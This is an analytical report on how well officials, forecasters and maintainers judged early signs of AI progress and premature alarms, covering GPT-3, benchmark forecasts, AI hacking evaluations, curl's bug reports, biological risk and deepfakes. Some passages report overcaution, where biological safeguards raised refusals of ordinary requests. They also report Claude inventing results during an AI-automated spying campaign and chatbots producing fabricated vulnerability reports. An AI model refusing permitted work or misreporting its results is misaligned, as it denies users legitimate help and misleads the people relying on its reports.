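The classic study of this problem is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter. Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 surprised American commanders, although their codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages for more than a year. Wohlstetter distinguishes signals, which point to the coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading signs around them. In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the locations of ships in Pearl Harbor. The request looks like a clear warning now, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much other intelligence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

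After an event, people know which signs mattered and forget the irrelevant ones that surrounded them. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant information before Pearl Harbor, but that it was obscured by far too much irrelevant information.

Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that one in ten new AI systems turns out to matter for policy, and that 90% of those produce a striking demonstration, as do 30% of the others. Out of 100 systems, 9 that matter and 27 that don't will then produce one, so an official who sees a striking demonstration should put the chance that the system matters at 25%. Someone who later looks back at one of the nine will find the warning obvious.

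An official who doubted GPT-3 could get better evidence than the officers in Hawaii had, because Japan hid its plans while OpenAI published its results. After OpenAI dropped the waiting list for the model in November 2021, a ministry could have settled many of its doubts by trying GPT-3 for an afternoon.

### What could people tell about GPT-3 in 2020?

There was plenty of misleading information about AI in 2020. In 2019, Elon Musk had predicted a million self-driving taxis by the end of 2020, but they did not appear. In July 2020, people filled social media with GPT-3's best outputs and had little reason to post its failures. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the GPT-3 hype was "way too much".

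The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best case for dismissing GPT-3, in an August article in *MIT Technology Review*. They gave the model short everyday situations to continue. In one, a thirsty person has accidentally added a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but had "no sense whatsoever about how those words relate to the world". The education writer Stephen Downes quoted that line and replied that the errors were all linguistic and that more data would fix them.

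The best argument for taking GPT-3 seriously was about how to test it. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from July, compares story openings that the model wrote from four slightly different prompts, with five attempts at each, and their quality varied enormously. A failure therefore proved only that the prompt had not worked, and the model might still manage the task with a different one. Marcus and Davis objected that a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell which wording will produce it.

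Both sides were right, because they were asking about different uses. Anyone who wants medical advice from a model needs to know how often it is wrong, but a spammer needs to know only how good its best output is, since bad attempts are easy to discard. Governments worried about misuse should have given more weight to the best output. Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* drew a similar lesson in September 2020, applying the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as talk produced without concern for whether it is true. On that view, a program that wrote fluently without regard to the facts was a reason to worry more.

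The record since then is mixed for both camps:

- Marcus and Davis warned that people could not trust what the model wrote. This held, as the lawyers who filed invented court cases in 2023 found out.
- They also treated the failures as a sign that this kind of program lacked any grasp of the world. This has held up badly, since later language models solved hard problems that they could not have memorised.
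- Downes expected more data to fix the errors. Bigger models did make fewer of them, but developers also changed their training methods, so data can't take all the credit.
- The claim that better prompts would reveal more ability held very well. In 2022, researchers found that models did much better at arithmetic problems if the prompt included worked examples.

It is hard to check whether a model has overcome an old failure. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a retest of questions that GPT-3 had once answered with nonsense. When asked about a link between Donald Trump's tweets and the economy, GPT-3 had earlier made a connection to the price of krill. In the retest it gave the same sensible answer every time, which raised the suspicion that OpenAI might have corrected those answers by hand. Unpublished problems are a better test, and the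 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, sets new ones every year. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025 but failed the hardest problem. In July 2026 several got a perfect score, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports.

In August 2020, a careful reader could have known that GPT-3 wrote convincing text but was unreliable on facts. That was enough to justify cheap measures such as advice to schools. A legislature planning a law for the late 2020s also needed to know how quickly the next models would improve, which this evidence did not show.

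### How well did forecasters do?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to predict AI progress on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Between 60 and 70 forecasters on Hypermind, a commercial platform, predicted the best score any AI system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The table gives the central forecasts for the first year.

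| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

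The forecasters also gave ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the result, but the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside them. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Even that pace had surprised Steinhardt. A separate group of experienced forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500, gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

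The size of the forecasters' error depended partly on luck. Google researchers announced the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If they had waited until 1 July, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single year's result is therefore poor evidence of forecasters' skill. But the score rose by more than 40 points in under a year, which almost none of the forecasters had thought likely.

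Forecasters could learn from the first year's surprise, though. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that his forecasts for the second year, and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus, were close to the results. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the score reached 69.6%, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Anyone who had followed the first round closely, including a government, could therefore have had a realistic view of the pace of progress by July 2022, more than four months before ChatGPT.

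A bigger test gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about world events. They argued with each other and could revise their forecasts. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

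| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached its actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI reached its actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but they also gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The four misses are not independent, because faster general progress would make all four outcomes more likely, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four.

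On the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the combined forecast did not beat the rule, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits a simple rule. Still, a ministry with no forecasters could have done at least as well by extending the trend in published scores.

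### Which forecasts ran too fast?

People sometimes overestimate technology. In the same tournament, the median expert expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, but it removed only 0.01 million. An official who had learned from such cases to halve every optimistic forecast would have had good reason to, but would have been wrong about AI.

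Forecasts have also overestimated AI progress, especially its effects on the world. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. They also predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 80.9%. Even with such high expectations, they underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking contests, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

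The boldest individual predictions did worse. Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records a prediction, made with 60% confidence, that an OpenAI model would in 2025 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, but none did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed that year gave the same 60% chance to AI solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

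The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed this panel again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as an affordable system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. Assuming that it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel also forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that it would complete 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the non-profit evaluator METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase that the experts expected by the end of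 the year had therefore occurred with more than seven months left.

Specialists also had trouble forecasting these advances. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 people, made new predictions on 14 January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) records that by the next month Cotra thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecaster moving the expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Revising a forecast quickly is good practice, but a government that needs three years to prepare can't do much with a date that moves by more than a year in three months.

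### What were the early signs of AI hacking ability?

There were several public signs in 2024 and 2025 that AI was getting better at hacking:

- In November 2024 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
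- OpenAI raised its rating of the cybersecurity risk from its own models from low to medium.
- In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which the attackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts.

Sceptics had reasonable answers. A hacking test gives the model a self-contained puzzle designed to have a solution, while a real network has defenders and may have no way in. AISI itself cautioned that its tests left out much of what determines real-world impact. Companies that sell AI gain from making it look powerful. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented results during the spying campaign. Some software maintainers had seen AI-assisted security reports and found them worthless. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that the project had "not seen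 a single valid security report done with AI help", as quoted by a forum user called Artwork.

By the end of 2025, sceptics needed a different explanation for each sign of progress. Commercial interest might explain what Anthropic and OpenAI reported, but not the results from a government laboratory. The artificial puzzles might have inflated AISI's scores, but the SQLite result involved real software. Together, these signs showed that the ability was real and growing, which was enough reason to speed up patching, even though they did not show that a model like Mythos was four months away.

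### How fast did AISI think hacking ability was growing?

AISI measures progress with time horizons, as METR does for software. It gives each hacking task a length, which is how long a human expert would take to do it. Experts have actually done more than a third of the tasks against the clock, and the other lengths are estimates. AISI then runs a model on the whole set and works out the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits a curve through the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every d months, a horizon of h₀ grows after t months to:

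h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the slower rate the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at the faster rate almost sixfold.

Two models then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Each of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos came out only about six months after Sonnet 4.5.

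These numbers are rougher than they look:

- The estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks, and few experts have timed them.
- Mythos and GPT-5.5 did so well that the tests can no longer measure their limits.
- The curve goes through a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the February figure.
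- AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This makes models comparable, but it understates what they can do with a bigger budget.

AISI also ran longer simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending the networks, and the attacker started with access to them. AISI doesn't know yet whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it warns that its curve is not a forecast.

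The February estimate was internal, and AISI published it only after testing Mythos. Before the Mythos announcement, anyone outside the British government who relied on AISI's figures would have planned for a doubling every eight months. METR's public results for software pointed to a doubling about every four months, but to rely on them, a security official would have had to assume that hacking ability was improving at the same speed.

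### How did one software project tell good reports from bad?

Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. In *The pressure*, Stenberg estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. A small team checks every vulnerability report. From 2019 the project also paid rewards for confirmed flaws, and it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them by the time it ended the rewards.

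For years the curl team confirmed over 15% of the reports it received. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, because people were asking chatbots to find a flaw and sending in whatever came back. The fake reports also became harder to spot. One from May 2025 described an attack in convincing detail and included output from a debugging tool. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports that Stenberg wasted far too much time on it before finding that the supposedly flawed function did not exist. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

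Over the same period, capable people who ran specialised AI tools on curl's code and checked the results found more than 100 bugs that years of other testing had missed. A maintainer who believed every AI report in 2025 would have lost most of the working day to false alarms, but concluding that AI could not find flaws would have left those bugs in place. Stenberg avoided both mistakes by judging a finding on whether somebody competent had checked it, rather than on whether AI had produced it.

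The reports from strangers then became good as well. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March. The team was again confirming 15 to 16% of reports, but they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. If 100 reports in 2025 contained five real flaws, the same period in 2026 would have brought 200 reports with about 31 real flaws, roughly six times as many. The end of the rewards may have discouraged some of the fake reports, but it can't explain the whole change, because the maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

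In May someone with access to Mythos scanned curl for the team. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work the team accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He also pointed out that other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, so the easy bugs had gone. The scan is good evidence that Mythos was not far ahead of its rivals on this code. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary software, which few people have searched so thoroughly.

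Curl still had many flaws to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that the June release fixed 18, a record for the project, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's newer scanning service to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. But when the service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in November, the team accepted only five, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, which suggests that the tools had become very good at finding mistakes but were still poor at identifying which ones were vulnerabilities.

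Curl recognised the advance quickly and was using AI tools by the autumn of 2025, within months of Stenberg's complaint that it had never received a valid AI report. The team was overwhelmed anyway. It refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its members could rest, and in October it began handling minor flaws in public, which gives attackers a little more time to exploit them but lets outsiders share the work.

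### Which delays were avoidable?

The table gives the date from which each group had enough public evidence to act, and compares it with what the group did.

| Who | Enough evidence from | What they did | Avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU governments, on general-purpose AI | August 2021 | Accepted that some duties should apply in December 2022 | 16 months |
| Education authorities, on machine-written homework | November 2021 | Mostly issued no guidance until well into 2023 | More than a year |
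| US cybersecurity officials, on faster patching | End of 2025 | Ordered three-day deadlines for the worst flaws in June 2026 | About 5 months |
| Curl's maintainers, on AI bug-finding | Around autumn 2025 | Began using the tools at about that time | Little or none |

August 2021 is a fair date for when EU governments could have recognised the problem. By then, researchers had told them that a general-purpose system already existed and that the draft law did not say who was responsible for it. Recognising this did not require a forecast, and even a sceptic who thought GPT-3 unreliable could have accepted both points. The 16-month delay did less harm than it might seem to have done, because most of the wait for the law had other causes.

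Education authorities had the least excuse for responding late. They could try GPT-3 from November 2021, which gave them a year to write a few pages of advice before ChatGPT reached their pupils.

The date for the American officials is the least certain. Someone who gave more weight to the fake reports of 2025 than to AISI's results might put it a few months later, in March 2026, when the good reports began to reach maintainers. The avoidable delay would then be about three months.

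AISI could have given others slightly more warning by publishing its February estimate at once, about two months before the Mythos announcement. That would have been enough time to tighten patching rules but not to train many people to check reports. AISI had some reason to hold back, since the estimate was based on a few models and put progress at almost twice the rate estimated three months earlier. Even at the faster rate, models would not have managed eight-hour hacking tasks until well into 2027, so it would be unfair to blame officials for not expecting a model that could do them in April 2026.

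## What has premature alarm about AI cost?

The best-known early alarms about AI have done little documented harm, mainly because hardly anyone acted on them. Hospitals went on training radiologists after a famous researcher told them to stop, and no leading laboratory paused its work when asked to in 2023. Companies and legislators did spend time and money on safeguards and laws, some of which may have been unnecessary. Early alarms may also have made officials less willing to believe later ones. This could be the greatest harm, but the best evidence for such an effect comes from tornado warnings and is mixed.

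### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which could write a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse. The company therefore released only a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. Journalists have summed up the decision ever since as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, was not sure it was the right one, and knew other researchers could reproduce the model.

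OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November, and gave some outside researchers early access to the biggest ones. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so holding back the full model gave the public very little protection. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but when OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Two graduate students from Brown University had already reproduced the model in August, using about $50,000 of computing.

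Most researchers had to wait nine months for the full model, or six if they used the students' copy. OpenAI used the delay to build a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, though it thought this too inaccurate to use alone. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

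OpenAI's 2019 warning was premature. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its models to write posts and comments, which is close to what it had predicted. None of the five had reached a large audience. The misuse has happened, but it is much less clear that it has done serious harm.

### Advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two should be judged separately, because a machine can become better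 at reading scans without making radiologists unnecessary.

Hospitals kept hiring and training radiologists despite this advice. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had about 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which doesn't suggest an oversupply. Radiologists do use AI, but as an assistant. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist whose AI tool saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney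 image.

The advice probably put some students off. A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Nobody seems to have counted these people, but the profession grew, so there were probably too few to matter nationally.

Following the advice would have done far more harm. If American programmes had stopped admitting people for five years from 2017, at roughly 1,100 places a year, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists. It could not have replaced them quickly once the mistake became obvious, because a radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school.

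Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and got the timing wrong, but he maintains that the direction was right, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. His defence is fair for image reading, where the forecast was early. But the forecast was a false alarm as advice on how many radiologists to train, since even his outer limit of ten years has passed and hospitals still want more of them.

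### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. The month before, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had drawn attention because students without scientific training got worrying answers from chatbots in about an hour. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

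Governments and companies took these warnings seriously. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for better screening by firms that make DNA to order, and leading AI developers began to test their models for biological risk before release.

Two studies in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams play attackers and draw up plans, some with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 scored slightly higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but these differences could have been due to chance. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest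 effect, but they did show that the models of 2023 did not make a dramatic difference.

Later models did better on paper:

- In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on practical questions chosen to match each expert's own specialty.
- In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial of a planning task, in which people who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. It released the model with stricter safeguards.
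- *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices did real laboratory work over eight weeks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, which is no significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

The laboratory trial is the most informative of these because it measured people's ability to do hands-on work. But it used models from mid-2025, so it can't establish what models from late 2026 add.

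The direct burden of the alarm has been the safeguards. Anthropic tested an early version of its filters, which increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Some of those refusals will have gone to biologists with good reasons for asking. The burden is small for a warning about mass death, but companies have carried it since 2025 on evidence that still doesn't show that a novice could carry out an attack.

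The warning was premature for the models of 2023. The three years Amodei gave ended in July 2026 without a large AI-assisted biological attack. But he had warned of an ability rather than predicted an attack, and part of that ability now exists. It is still unclear whether the rest will follow.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. It was particularly worried by AI-made content, in a year when countries with about half the world's population were due to hold elections. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received a faked call from President Biden, which seemed to confirm the fear.

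In February, twenty technology companies promised to help detect and label deceptive election content. By the November election, about 20 American states had passed laws on political deepfakes. Meta said it rejected 590,000 requests to generate images of the candidates and President Biden in the month before the vote.

Several groups then counted the fakes, and none found as many as people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 AI-made items that went viral during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections. They found no evidence that such material had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database of cases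 from around the world and saw no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78, such as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They judged that people could have made the deceptive items without AI for little money.

These counts are incomplete. Researchers find what spreads in public, but may miss a fake voice message in a private chat group or an image so convincing that nobody questions it. Meta also has an interest in reporting low figures. Still, a campaign big enough to swing a national election would have been hard to hide from everyone looking for one.

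Some of the precautions did other kinds of harm. California passed a law against deceptive election content in September 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later because it restricted too much lawful speech, including parody. Talk of deepfakes also made it easier to dismiss real images. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. Politicians have always denied inconvenient evidence, so alarm about deepfakes doesn't fully explain such claims.

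AI could make convincing deepfakes by 2024, but the fear that they would decide that year's elections was a false alarm. Precautions are a weak explanation, because open-weight image and voice generators were freely available, and anyone who wanted to deceive voters could use them to get around Meta's refusals. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that people who want misinformation already have plenty. If they are right, better fakes won't change much in later elections either.

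### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda or eliminate all jobs.

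No leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

The pause never happened, so it had no direct cost. If everybody had complied, users would have received later models, and their benefits, up to six months late. The letter asked the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules. Competing companies probably could not have agreed on any in six months, given that the EU had by then spent almost two years on one law.

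Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter distracted people from harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments are evidence against distraction among the public, but it could still happen in newspapers, which have limited space, and among officials, who have limited time.

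It is hard to call the letter right or wrong because most of its warnings had no date. The pause it proposed did have a date, which looks premature. Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public only three years later, and a pause in the summer of 2023 would have ended long before anyone knew what dangers that model would pose.

### The postponed EU duties

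A law can also come too early, even if it addresses a real problem. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to delay them. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

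The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The law sets general goals, such as suitable accuracy and human oversight, and leaves European standards bodies to specify what companies should do to meet them. The Commission had asked for those standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Several member states had also failed to appoint the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

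People drew very different lessons from the delay:

- Many European companies thought the law itself was the trouble. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause because the rules were unclear and overlapping.
- Digital rights groups saw a retreat under pressure from industry and the American government. They pointed out that job applicants and welfare claimants would go unprotected for longer, and that a company with a poor system had gained by waiting.
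- A less dramatic reading is that the legislators set a date without allowing for the lead time of the standards.

The last reading best explains the length of the delay, but it doesn't rule out the others. A government that was committed enough to the duties could have applied them with provisional guidance, and companies that wanted the duties removed had a strong incentive to stress the missing standards.

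The cost to companies that prepared on time depends on whether they have to redo the work. The Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost about €9,000 to €14,500 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Spending that money 16 months early costs only about €600 to €1,000 at an interest rate of 5%. If the final standards require different work, a company could lose most of the original sum. A study for the Commission also estimated that a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 or more to set one up, so small firms had much more to lose from guessing wrong.

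This does not make the high-risk rules a false alarm. Employers were already using AI to sort applicants when the Commission wrote its proposal, and the reason for postponing the duties was not that the risks had turned out to be imaginary. The mistake was in the schedule, and most of the resulting harm falls on the people the rules were meant to protect.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

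Tornado warnings are a good test of this because American forecasters issue many of them and can check each one. About three in four are false alarms. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado comes outside the stated time or place, so its figures include some warnings that would count as premature in this report.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Using regression to hold other factors constant, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. The result held under other definitions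 of the areas and periods.

This evidence is serious but indirect. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. An area with many false alarms might have other problems, such as weaker houses or storms that are hard to forecast, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behaviour more directly by asking people what they had done in response to a tornado warning within the past month. Each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm rate reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 2%, so a county 10 points higher had odds about 18% lower. But people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true rate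 in most areas was over half. It's not obvious how a false-alarm rate that people don't notice could change what they do, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect. In a survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Most people reported feeling relieved after a warning came to nothing, and 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen next time, though they may have been flattering themselves. The study also had little variation in false alarms to work with, since the average share was about 87% and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every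 warning had been false.

Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect either. A reasonable reading is that repeated false alarms do reduce people's response to warnings in some places, but by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The weather service has changed its practice because of this risk. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters now want stronger evidence before they issue a warning, which makes them more likely to miss a tornado.

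False alarms are costly even if everybody keeps responding to warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. If three-quarters of those hours were spent under false alarms, the false alarms cost about $2 billion a year.

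### Have early AI warnings made officials more sceptical?

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that premature alarm has cost campaigners credibility. To win support for strict rules on future AI systems, they had to describe vivid dangers. They usually hedged, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and officials remembered the frightening part. Leicht's main example is biological weapons. Some decision-makers came away thinking the risk was more urgent than the facts justified, and when studies suggested that current models gave little help with such weapons, the campaigners who had relied on the issue lost credibility.

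The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht names no official who changed their mind and cites no survey of officials. Leicht thinks the risks are real, but objects to the timing. Leicht recommends building expert institutions such as the AI safety institutes first and leaving binding rules until the dangers are more tangible, but accepts that this advice works less well if AI abilities improve suddenly. Hacking ability improved rather suddenly in April 2026.

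In June 2026, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* pointed out that several people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement had gone on to found Anthropic, and described their method as "scare, hype, release". Marcus wrote this after Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, which the US government suspended three days after its release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* makes the same comparison but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic could point to thousands of flaws in widely used software, while OpenAI in 2019 had only a list of things that might happen.

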